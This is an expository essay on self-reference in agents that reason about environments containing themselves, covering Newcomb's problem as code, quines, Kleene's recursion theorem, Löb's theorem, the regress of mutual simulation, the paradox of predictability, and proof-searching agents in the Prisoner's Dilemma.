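# Self-reference and infinite regress in agents that reason about their own environment

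## Programs that contain and describe each other: the background

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it knows about their outcomes. Most of its problems treat the agent as separate from its environment, so the agent can simply compare the outcomes of its actions. This separation fails when the environment contains the agent, a copy of it, or a predictor that works through its reasoning. To predict what such an environment will do, the agent has to predict its own choice, which is what it is trying to decide. If it simulates the environment step by step, the simulation must include the agent running the same simulation, and so on without end. Logicians have studied self-reference since the 1930s, and their results supply most of the tools for distinguishing harmless self-reference from the kind that makes the agent's reasoning fail.

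### The agent inside the world program

The problem becomes exact when both the world and the agent are computer programs. The world program, U(), takes no input and returns a number, the payoff. The agent program, A(), returns a whole number that stands for an action. U() calls A(). Both programs are deterministic, and A() has the source code of both. Vladimir Slepnev posed the problem in this form in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The task is to write an A() that makes U() return as much as possible for many different world programs, without knowing in advance which one will call it.

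His example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle of decision theory. A player faces two boxes and may take either the closed box alone or both. The open box holds 1,000 dollars. A very reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 dollars into the closed box if it foresaw that the player would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Let action 1 be taking the closed box alone and action 2 taking both. The whole problem then fits into a few lines:

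```
def U():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return closed_box + (open_box if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to A() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Since A() is deterministic, both calls return the same number, so U() returns 1,000,000 if A() returns 1, and 1,000 if A() returns 2. In this version, no player can fool the predictor and leave with 1,001,000.

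Textbooks usually state a control problem as a function of variables that the controller can set. U() has no variables, and *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains why the places where it calls A() should not be treated as variables. If each call is replaced with the full text of A(), U() becomes one long program with nothing to mark which part is the agent. The predictor also need not use the agent's own code. Suppose the line that fills the closed box calls a different program, A2(), which always returns the same number as A() but has very different code. An agent that counts only the visible call to A() as its own action will treat the content of the closed box as fixed, find that taking both boxes adds 1,000 either way, and end up with 1,000. The usual notation, in which the world is a function of the agent's action, encourages this error because it shows only one of the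 two routes from action to payoff. Nesov concluded that the problem statement should contain no such function, and that the agent should have to work out how the payoff depends on its action.

Drahflow, a reader of Nesov's essay, asked why the agent should not replace the call with each possible action in turn, run the result and keep the best action. This works for the short program above, and Slepnev admitted, when a reader made a similar point to him, that his own method adds little in that case. Substitution fails with A2() because it leaves that call unchanged. The trial runs therefore change the choice but not the prediction, and taking both boxes scores best. Each trial also has to run A2() to the end, which is difficult if A2() reaches its answer by working through the same problem.

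A program without inputs has a fixed output, so the payoff seems settled before the agent begins. Nesov granted that the text of U() determines the payoff, but it does not follow that the agent can work the payoff out. A() usually cannot deduce in advance that it returns 1, but it can make this true by returning 1. Doing so also makes true everything that follows from that fact, including the payoff.

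This way of framing decisions grew out of online discussions from about 2009 on. According to Nesov, Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested in debates about his timeless decision theory that a decision can control the world at more points than the agent's physical location. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) then had the agent infer those points, though Dai left the inference to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev replaced the module with a search for formal proofs, first for the Prisoner's Dilemma and later in general. He credited Nesov's idea of "ambient control" as the direct ancestor of his version. In ambient control, the agent has no fixed place from which it acts and has to find out where its decision matters.

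### How a program can hold its own text

A() must have its own full source code, but pasting that code into A() as a quotation doesn't work. The pasted text makes the program longer, and the quotation is then incomplete because it doesn't include itself. Pasting in the longer program creates the same problem, and this continues without end because each complete copy would have to contain another complete copy.

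The way out is to store a recipe for the text instead of the text. An English instruction shows the trick:

> Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be worded so that anyone who obeys it writes down that same instruction. The wording is used twice, once as an order and once as text to copy. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter named programs that print their own source code this way *quines*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. According to the *Quine* page on Esolang, a wiki on unusual programming languages, enthusiasts consider it cheating for a quine to open its own file.

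An agent needs to do more with its text than print it. Here is a Python program that first rebuilds its own source and then uses it:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores a template, t, which is the text of the whole program with a gap, written %r, where the template should go. (Inside the quotation, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of t, and the result, me, is the complete source, including the first line. The third line can do anything with me; here it counts the characters and prints 67. There is no infinite regress because the program stores only a template with a gap and produces the full text when it runs.

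A() can get the source code of U() in the same way. It stores the text of U() with a gap wherever the text of A() belongs, and fills each gap with `me`, its own source code. It then has both source codes in full, even though U() contains A() and A() describes U().

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in any computable task and in every general-purpose programming language. Stephen Kleene published it in 1938 in a paper on notations for infinite ordinals, "with little explanation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* put it. By the theorem, for every computable function f(n, y) there is a program with number n that, given y, returns exactly what f(n, y) returns. A programmer may therefore write "let n be the code of this program" and use n in the rest of the program. As the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*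 notes describe, one designs a machine on the assumption that its input includes its own description, and the theorem then supplies a machine for which the assumption holds. The machine does not have its description at the start, as course notes from the University of South Carolina stress, so it spends the first part of its run obtaining it.

The proof generalizes the template trick. *Notes on the Recursion Theorem* (Tarjan, 2012) gives a short version. Here ⟨M⟩ is the text of a program M, and T is the task, a program that takes a program text and an input x.

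1. Let D be a program that turns ⟨M⟩ into the text of a new program: "on input x, run M on ⟨M⟩ and x".
2. Let E be the program that, on ⟨M⟩ and x, first applies D to ⟨M⟩ and then runs T on the result and x.
3. Let R be the program whose text is D(⟨E⟩).

By step 1, R(x) = E(⟨E⟩, x), which equals T(D(⟨E⟩), x) by step 2. Since D(⟨E⟩) is ⟨R⟩, R(x) = T(⟨R⟩, x), so R carries out the task on its own text.

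Robert Soare, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, called the usual proof of the recursion theorem "very short but mysterious" and advised readers to picture it as a diagonal argument that fails. Cantor's diagonal method produces something missing from a list by changing every item on the diagonal. The method fails on a suitable table of programs when the change is computable, because the changed diagonal is then itself a row of the table. Where that row crosses the diagonal, the change does not affect what the program computes.

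The theorem lets a program use its own source code, but it does not guarantee that the program can finish a computation about that code. If the function f is undefined for some input, program n never returns an answer on that input.

In UDT the agent also uses its self-description to recognise itself. If it finds its own source code in the world, it can infer that this code will return the same output it does, even before it knows what that output is. *Identity and quining in UDT* argues that source code is a poor criterion of identity. In the essay's "anti-Newcomb problem", the predictor ignores the player and fills the closed box according to what a UDT agent would do in the player's place. For a UDT agent this is the same as the ordinary Newcomb problem, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000. A player who follows causal decision theory, which counts only the physical effects of an act,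 takes both and gets 1,001,000. The essay proposes that an agent should identify itself by its origin, meaning the program or programmer that built it. A commenter, Manfred, replied that one can design a predictor to punish any decision procedure, so a loss in one such case proves little. The essay's author answered a similar complaint by noting that the payoff here depends only on what the player decides and not on how, which makes this the kind of problem UDT is supposed to handle. The dispute is about what an agent should count as itself, and it doesn't affect whether an agent can contain a description of itself.

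### Stating facts about programs in arithmetic

To reason about U() without running it, the agent needs a language for stating facts about programs and rules for deriving those facts. A formal theory provides both. It consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether a given list of formulas is a proof. The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes in detail. Its axioms cover zero, the next number after any given number, addition and multiplication. PA also includes induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

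These axioms don't mention programs, so statements about programs have to be coded as statements about numbers. A finished run of a program is a finite list of machine states, and a single number can code such a list, much as a computer file is one long binary number. We can check mechanically whether a given number codes a correct run of A() that ends in the output 1. For every mechanical question about numbers, PA has a formula that it can prove in each case where the answer is yes and refute in each case where the answer is no. So "A() returns 1" becomes the arithmetical statement "there is a number x that codes a run of A() ending in the output 1". If A() returns 1, PA can prove this statement using the number that codes the run. If A() runs forever, no such number exists, but PA may be unable to prove that.

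Proofs are finite lists too, so they can be coded as numbers in the same way. This lets PA express claims about what PA can prove. "PA proves p" becomes the statement that some number codes a proof of p, which logicians write as □p and read as "box p".

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, since a consistent theory can still prove that some program halts when it actually runs forever. An inconsistent theory is useless because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an agent could use the theory to prove that U() returns a trillion.

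Sentences can refer to themselves by the same device as programs. The diagonal lemma states that, in PA or any theory with a little arithmetic, for every property C that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that the theory proves "D if and only if the sentence with D's code number has C". Panu Raatikainen gives the construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2025). It uses the formula B(x), "putting the number x into the formula with code x yields a sentence that has property C". This formula has its own code number, k, and putting k into it gives the sentence B(k), which we call D. D is therefore true exactly if putting k into the formula with code k yields a sentence that has C. That sentence is D itself, so D is true exactly if D has C. Many authors gloss D as "I have property C", but the lemma establishes only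 that D and the sentence attributing C to D provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 use a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove "PA proves G", which is equivalent to the negation of G. PA would then be inconsistent. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent. The second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Other theories can prove PA's consistency, as Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers. A consistent theory strong enough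 to contain his argument still cannot prove its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem

G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which PA proves "H if and only if □H". Nothing obvious settles whether H is provable. If PA proves H, then H is true, and if it does not, H is false, and both pictures hang together. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves H. His paper contains a more general result, which he credited to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin:

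**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

Löb's theorem is surprising because □p → p means only that if p has a proof in PA, then p is true. Since PA is sound, every sentence of this form is true, yet PA proves □p → p only when it already proves p, and then the implication is of no use. If p is 0 = 1, then □p → p is equivalent to the consistency of PA, and Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA could prove its own consistency only if it also proved 0 = 1.

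The proof, which follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, needs three facts about provability in PA:

- (a) If PA proves p, then PA proves □p.
- (b) PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- (c) PA proves □p → □□p.

Assume that PA proves □p → p. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L, in effect "if this sentence is provable, then p", for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → p). The rest takes a few steps, each of them inside PA:

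1. From L ↔ (□L → p), PA proves L → (□L → p). By (a), and then (b) twice, it proves □L → (□□L → □p).
2. By (c), PA proves □L → □□L. Together with step 1 this gives □L → □p.
3. The assumption □p → p turns step 2 into □L → p.
4. But □L → p is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. By (a), PA proves □L. With step 3, PA proves p.

Replacing "provable" with "true" in L turns the same reasoning into a paradox. "If this sentence is true, then p" would establish any p, because p follows from "p is true" without any further assumption. In the proof above, step 3 has to assume that □p implies p, which PA does not prove in general. This is why self-reference through provability gives theorems rather than the contradictions that come from self-reference through truth.

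Löb's theorem applies directly to programs. Let A() be a program that searches through all proofs in PA and returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof of "A() returns 1". PA can prove from the source code that if such a proof exists, A() will find it and return 1. If we write p for "A() returns 1", this statement is □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves p, so the search succeeds and A() returns 1. A program that ran itself to find its own output would never return, because each run would first have to start another.

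## Why mutual simulation never finishes

The most direct way for an agent to learn its payoff is to run U() and look at the result. The following agent for Newcomb's problem does this, taking only the closed box if U() returns 1,000,000 and both boxes otherwise.

```
def A():
    payoff = U()
    return 1 if payoff == 1000000 else 2
```

When U() runs, it needs the agent's action to fill the closed box, so it calls A(). A() needs the payoff, so it calls U() again. The new run of U() also has to fill the box, so it calls A(), and the cycle repeats. Every call waits for the one it started, so none of them returns, and the program never computes a payoff or chooses an action. On a real computer, each unfinished call takes up memory, so the chain eventually ends with an error. Python allows about a thousand nested calls by default.

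### Counting the steps

Let T(A) be the number of steps that A() takes before it returns an answer, and T(U) the same for U(). The argument that neither program ever answers has three premises:

- Simulating one step of a program costs at least one step.
- Each program runs the other to the end.
- Neither program answers before that run has ended.

A() therefore takes at least one step for every step of U(), plus at least one more to start the run, so T(A) ≥ 1 + T(U). By the same reasoning, T(U) ≥ 1 + T(A). Combining the two inequalities gives T(A) ≥ 2 + T(A), which no finite number satisfies.

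The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs or the agent's rule for choosing, so a better rule doesn't help. A faster computer doesn't help either, because T counts steps, not seconds. A longer loop has the same problem. If A() runs U(), U() runs a separate predictor A2(), and A2() runs A(), then T(A) ≥ 3 + T(A).

A version of this problem arose in a philosophical dispute about human choice. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined a person who wants above all to falsify any prediction of his choice. Nobody tells him the prediction, but he has the same information as the predictor, so he works it out himself and does something else. Scriven concluded that nobody can rationally predict this person's choice from that information, however much of it there is.

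In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise. The amount of calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the avoider does, and vice versa. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts is enough for both, an assumption they called the Compatibility Premise. They thought ordinary language makes it easy to miss. Against any given avoider, some predictor can do enough calculation to finish, and against any given predictor, some avoider can, but it doesn't follow that both can finish against each other.

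Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept the Compatibility Premise, and they thought that Scriven's conclusion, which follows from it, was a convincing reason to reject it. If each side works by simulating the other to the end, the inequalities directly contradict the premise, since each would need more steps than the other takes. Who wins then depends on who can calculate more. The predictor will be right if they finish while the avoider is still calculating, because the avoider doesn't yet have a prediction to defy, but can only guess if they don't finish.

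Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit, who puts off his choice until he has finished calculating. If the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and each keeps going until it is done. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true, so neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle, so they rejected unlimited avoiders. But programs have no deadline unless someone writes one in, so when A() and U() call each other, they calculate endlessly.

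### Ways to break the loop

Methods for avoiding the regress deny different premises. The simplest change is to let only one side simulate. If A() just returns 1, U() runs it in a step or two and returns 1,000,000. T(U) still depends on T(A), but T(A) no longer depends on T(U). Replacing the call to A() with each possible action in turn has the same effect, as long as the world contains no disguised copy of the agent.

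A more general safeguard is to rank programs and let each one examine only programs below it, so that every chain of calls ends. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) require their agents to consult only simpler third parties for this reason. They compare the rule to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which avoids paradoxes in logic by letting each set contain only things of a lower level. The ranking does not cover two programs of equal rank that examine each other, which is the case that matters most in games.

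Stopping the simulation early does not fully solve the problem. Suppose A() runs U() for at most 10,000 steps and takes both boxes if it has no result by then. Every call now ends, but the simulated U() contains a complete run of A(), which uses up 10,000 steps, so the outer run always reaches its limit first. A() takes both boxes every time and gets 1,000, the same as if it had simulated nothing. A limit is useful only if the inner runs can stop sooner than the outer ones. Later methods allow this by limiting the depth of nesting or by giving each level a small chance of stopping.

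A program can also determine what another program returns without running it. For example, if a program counts to a trillion and then returns 7, anyone who reads the code can prove in a few lines that it returns 7, long before the count would end. Agents that search for proofs rely on this, as do agents written as formulas of provability logic and agents that consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. U() may still run such an agent to the end, but the length of the agent's search no longer depends on how long U() runs.

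The remaining premise concerns how much computation a simulated step takes. Simulators can't reduce it by storing results and reusing them when a call repeats, as programs often do, because no earlier call has finished and produced a result. A simulator that skips some steps must have another reason to trust the result, and then it is reasoning about the program instead of running it.

### Self-description, self-execution and self-defeat

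The regress is easy to confuse with two other kinds of self-reference. A program may contain its own description, which is harmless, or it may run in an environment that makes all its predictions false, which is worse than a regress. Short programs show the differences.

This one chooses an action by measuring its own source code, which it rebuilds from a template:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(1 if len(me) < 100 else 2)'
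me = t % t
print(1 if len(me) < 100 else 2)
```

The program prints 2, since its text is 103 characters long, and stops. It treats its text as data and never has to execute it.

The next program executes itself:

```
def A():
    return A()
```

A mutual simulation never returns, but it is not contradictory. If x is the value it returns, the code requires only that x = x, which is true of every value. The program never arrives at a value because none of its steps selects one.

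The last program takes a prediction of its own output and does the opposite:

```
def D(prediction):
    return 2 if prediction == 1 else 1
```

D halts immediately on every input, so there is no regress. But a correct prediction x would have to satisfy D(x) = x, and neither 1 nor 2 does. Unlimited time and computing power would not help a predictor here, because there is no correct answer to compute.

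The agent that runs U() in Newcomb's problem resembles the program that calls itself. If it returned 1, U() would pay 1,000,000, and its rule would then tell it to return 1. If it returned 2, U() would pay 1,000, and its rule would tell it to return 2. Both outcomes fit the code and simulation reaches neither, so it is reasonable to look for a better method of finding one. Now swap the 1 and the 2 in the agent's last line:

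```
def A():
    payoff = U()
    return 2 if payoff == 1000000 else 1
```

This version has no consistent output, because it would have to return 2 if it returned 1, and 1 if it returned 2. No contradiction results, since it too runs forever and never returns anything. The two agents behave the same way from the outside, but a better method could fix only the original.

### Predictors that have to reveal their predictions

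Philosophers call a program like D a counterpredictive device. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If the box is told that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Such a box would be easy to build in a deterministic world, where the laws and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. The puzzle is that a predictor who knows the laws and the complete past state has all the information that determines the outcome, yet if the predictor has to show the box its prediction, that prediction will be wrong.

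The debate about self-prediction goes back to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that a machine inside a deterministic world cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his paper. Two concern information: a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and it cannot hold enough information about itself. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it has then.

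Rummens and Cuypers answer that one could build a predictor that refuses mathematical questions and prints an error message, and nothing prevents it from predicting an error message. They set the other two arguments aside because they want a limit that would hold even for a predictor with all the information it could use. Quining only partly weakens Popper's point about self-description. A program can have its complete source code, but that doesn't give it a running record of every state it passes through, including the states in which it makes the record.

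MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagined a scientist who can see everything in your brain and writes down what it is about to do. If the description is about your breathing, reading it may excite you and change your breathing. The scientist can allow for this and look for a description that will be accurate once you have read it. But if it is about the part of the brain that takes in the description itself, MacKay argued, believing it changes the state it describes. The scientist can correctly believe it as long as he keeps it to himself, but you would be wrong to believe it. MacKay called such a description "logically indeterminate" for you, and used the idea to argue that your decision is real even if your brain is a mechanism.

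The usual objection to MacKay's argument is to his notion of truth. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he counts a prediction as true only if it would stay correct after the person it is about had learned of it and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false, even if its author never shows it to anyone. They find this implausible because the action depends on earlier physical events, including whether anyone reveals the prediction.

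Let P be the prediction, 0 or 1, and let A be the device's action. A successful prediction requires P = A. If the device reads P and does the opposite, then A = not-P, so the predictor has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. Extra knowledge doesn't help. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that P will be 0 and A will be 1. But the predictor can't fix the error by printing 1, because the device would then do 0. If the device always did what was predicted, the equation would be P = P, and any prediction would come true.

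An observer outside the world does not have this difficulty, because the device cannot respond to the observer's prediction. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting conditions. For a prediction made inside the world, the laws already fix both P and A, so requiring P = A puts three conditions on two quantities, and the conditions may conflict. An outside prediction is an additional quantity that the laws do not fix, so it can match A.

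Scriven had considered this outsider too. He replied that the avoider might want to defy the third party as well, though with n alternatives he can defy at most n − 1 predictors. This reply works against another person in the same world, but not against an observer outside it whose prediction equals the action. To defy that prediction, the avoider would have to do something other than what he does.

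Rummens and Cuypers deny that the paradox has anything to do with calculating speed, and they count Lewis and Richardson among those who got this wrong. They read Lewis and Richardson as describing a predictor and an avoider who revise their predictions back and forth until one runs out of time. But Lewis and Richardson said explicitly that reversals don't matter and that the avoider defies whatever prediction comes out last. The two pairs were analysing different situations. Rummens and Cuypers consider a device that receives the prediction, so it has nothing to calculate and speed is irrelevant. Lewis and Richardson consider Scriven's avoider, who has to calculate the prediction himself, so it matters whether both sides can finish. Rummens and Cuypers treat this difference as minor because they assume that the predictor can always complete its calculation in finite time, an assumption that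 fails when two programs simulate each other.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, reports Garrett and Joaquin's reply that the puzzle doesn't need a solution. They argue that a perfect predictor that meets a working counterpredictive device is logically impossible, and that a logical impossibility needs no explanation. Dorst grants that there may be nothing more to say, but would still prefer an explanation if one exists, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem holds.

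He compares the case with Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If such a tester existed, one could write a program that applies the tester to its own text, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about that program, so no such tester exists. A() therefore cannot avoid the regress by using a general test to check, before every simulation, whether the run will end.

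Ismael argues that no predictor inside the world can have the information the puzzle assumes. A list of past events, however long, never settles what happens next, because something not on the list could still interfere. To rule that out, a predictor would have to know that the list is complete, which nobody inside the world can know. Relativity strengthens her case because no influence travels faster than light, so some events that help determine what happens here tomorrow cannot have affected anything here today.

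Ismael's earlier paper, *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), gives a different answer, which Dorst defends. It relies on the view, named after David Hume, that the laws of nature are only patterns in the whole history of the world. On this view, whether something is a law depends partly on the future, so a future counterpredictive device can prevent a predictor from knowing the laws now.

Neither explanation applies to programs. U() has no inputs, so nothing outside can interfere with it, and A() has U()'s complete text. That text exists before U() runs, so it is not a summary of the run. If U() contained D and passed A()'s output to it as a prediction, A() would have everything Ismael's predictor lacks, but it would still have to predict wrongly or not at all. Garrett and Joaquin's reply seems to be enough for this case.

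Researchers still disagree about what the paradox implies for free will. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses it to argue against scientific determinism. According to *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024), it has no bearing on determinism or on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The construction of D does not support Takács's conclusion, because D is deterministic and anyone who doesn't have to feed it the prediction can say exactly what it will do.

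One of Ismael's examples is closer to the position of an agent that has to choose. A predictor shows its answers on a screen. If it is asked whether the answer about to appear is "no", whatever it shows will be false. But any reply will be true if the question is what answer is about to appear, so the predictor is free to choose its reply. An agent that asks what A() will return is in much the same position, as long as predicting an answer doesn't itself make that answer's outcome worse.

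### Two players who read each other's code

The regress doesn't need a world program that contains a predictor, since two ordinary players can produce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more, yet both do better by cooperating than by defecting. Now let the players be programs that can read each other's source code. It seems sensible to run the opponent and cooperate if it does:

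```
def A(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent(A) == "C" else "D"

def B(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent(B) == "C" else "D"
```

A's simulation finishes immediately if the opponent always cooperates or always defects, and A then copies the opponent's move. The simulation never finishes against B, because A(B) calls B(A), which calls A(B). Barasz and colleagues mention this strategy as the natural first idea and drop it because of the regress. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the same work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, does the same. The same running-time argument applies, with T(B) in place of T(U).

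Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the two programs. If B did the opposite of what A does, neither would fit. An alternative to simulation is to look directly for a pair of moves that fits both programs. Barasz and colleagues attribute such a method to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, but object that in many interesting cases there are several such pairs or none, so the method doesn't determine what a program should do. FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will, has a way of selecting one pair.

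A cruder solution from the 1980s avoids running the opponent by comparing source code. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It uses quining to get its own code, always halts, and never cooperates with a defector. But it also defects against programs that follow the same rule and are written differently. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of recursion theory, so the two would presumably defect against each other.

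By then, game theorists had begun to ask what a fully rational player would look like as a program. In 1987, Ken Binmore proposed modeling players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and having them exchange Gödel numbers before play. A machine's Gödel number encodes its complete description, so the exchange lets each player simulate the other, which makes the regress possible. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore held that a rational player should not only succeed against copies of itself but also have "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

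A player of this kind has to do well against every program it might meet. Barasz and colleagues describe negative results by Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992 as showing that optimal play is impossible for Turing machines that can read each other's code. A short argument, which may differ from theirs, shows why one should expect such a result.

In a game where two players each pick 1 or 2, the first player wins if the picks match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose a program R always halts and, as first player, always gives the best reply to what its opponent does. Its opponent could be a program that uses quining to get its own text, runs R on that text, and picks the number R doesn't. This opponent halts because R does, and R loses. So no program that always halts can reply best to every opponent that always halts. The opponent is D with a simulation added to obtain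 the prediction, and the simulation ends because R answers without running the opponent to completion. The argument doesn't depend on how R reaches its answer, so it also applies if R searches for proofs.

This trap doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is the best reply to either move. But an opponent that can read code may also base its move on which program it faces. For any program R, someone can write an opponent that defects against R and cooperates with every other program. R then gets at most 1 against it, while any other program that always defects gets 3, even if its code differs from R's by a single character.

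## Searching for proofs about the world instead of running it

An agent can learn what U() would return without running it, by proving the answer from the program's text. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an agent that searches for proofs in PA of statements about its own actions, of the form "if A() returns a, then U() returns u". After going through every proof up to a fixed length, it returns the action a from the proven statement with the highest u.

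```
def A():
    action, payoff = 2, -1
    for text in all_texts(LIMIT):
        found = proved_conditional(text)
        if found and found.payoff > payoff:
            action, payoff = found.action, found.payoff
    return action
```

Here all_texts lists every string of symbols up to length LIMIT. For each string, proved_conditional checks whether it proves a conditional about action 1 or action 2 and, if so, gives the action and the payoff. This version returns 2 if the search finds nothing. Slepnev left that case open and suggested a random action or zero.

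### Why the search ends

A() checks finitely many strings, up to LIMIT, and each check takes finitely many steps, so A() always halts. Its running time T(A) depends on LIMIT, not on T(U). U() still runs A() twice, so T(U) is greater than T(A), but T(A) no longer has to be greater than T(U). One reader worried that the agent would never finish if U() were a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of it. Slepnev answered that A() only lists proofs and never calls itself.

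In the relevant proofs, A() is the name of an unknown number. A proof can show how the payoff depends on A() without working out what A() returns, just as we can show that x + 1 − x = 1 without knowing x.

Some proofs amount to simulations, because a complete record of a run proves what the program returns. The search therefore includes records of short runs of other programs in the world. It can't include a record of A()'s own run, which goes through every string up to LIMIT and so is far longer than LIMIT. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai describes a side effect he called the "unintentional simulation" problem. If two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one has 10^100 steps to decide while the other has vastly more, the second is likely to find a proof that works by simulating the first, even though its programmer never told it to run its opponent.

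### Newcomb's problem, line by line

To prove a conditional, one assumes the premise, derives the conclusion, and then states that the first implies the second. The assumption doesn't have to be true. In Newcomb's problem the agent needs two such derivations:

| Line of U() | Assume A() returns 1 | Assume A() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `open_box = 1000` | The open box holds 1,000. | The open box holds 1,000. |
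| `closed_box = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000` | 1 is not 2, so the closed box holds 1,000,000. | The closed box holds 0. |
| `return closed_box + (open_box if A() == 2 else 0)` | U() returns 1,000,000 + 0 = 1,000,000. | U() returns 0 + 1,000 = 1,000. |

The table gives the two conditionals "if A() returns 1, then U() returns 1,000,000" and "if A() returns 2, then U() returns 1,000". Neither derivation uses A()'s code, as Slepnev also notes in a later essay, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The derivations don't need a separate proof that A() halts either, since a program that returns 1 has halted. The agent compares the two payoffs and returns 1.

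### Why the chosen payoff is the real one

A() returns only one number, so at least one of these premises is false. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false premise is true whether or not its conclusion is true. The agent may therefore seem able to prove something absurd about an action and be misled.

Suppose the agent returns 2. It must then have found a proof of "if A() returns 2, then U() returns u" with u at least 1,000,000, because otherwise the conditional for action 1 would have led it to return 1. PA is sound, so the conditional for action 2 is true, and since A() returns 2, U() returns u. But U() returns only 1,000 when A() returns 2. This is a contradiction, so the agent returns 1.

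The first half of this argument applies to any world program. When the agent acts on any conditional, its action makes the premise true, so it receives the payoff stated in the conclusion.

Slepnev's argument explains why the rejected action also looks sensible to the agent. Suppose PA proved that action 2 leads to 1,000 and also that it leads to 2,000. Then "A() returns 2" would imply 1,000 = 2,000, and a contradiction implies everything, including a payoff of a trillion. Action 1 could not have an equally absurd payoff, because the agent returns one of the two and a sound theory cannot refute both. The agent would therefore find the proof of the trillion payoff and return 2, which would make 1,000 equal to 2,000. That is impossible, so the agent never finds such a pair of proofs, except perhaps so close to LIMIT that no room is left for the extra steps. Taking both boxes looks to the agent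 like a consistent possibility worth 1,000, although it contradicts what the agent does.

The argument assumes that PA is sound and that LIMIT is large enough for the useful proofs. If LIMIT admitted the proof about action 2 but not the one about action 1, the agent would take both boxes and correctly expect 1,000. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the limit "a magic constant" because the text of U() does not specify how large it must be. Slepnev also restricted his claim to worlds that depend only on what A() returns, because a world program that reads the agent's code can single out any agent for a low payoff.

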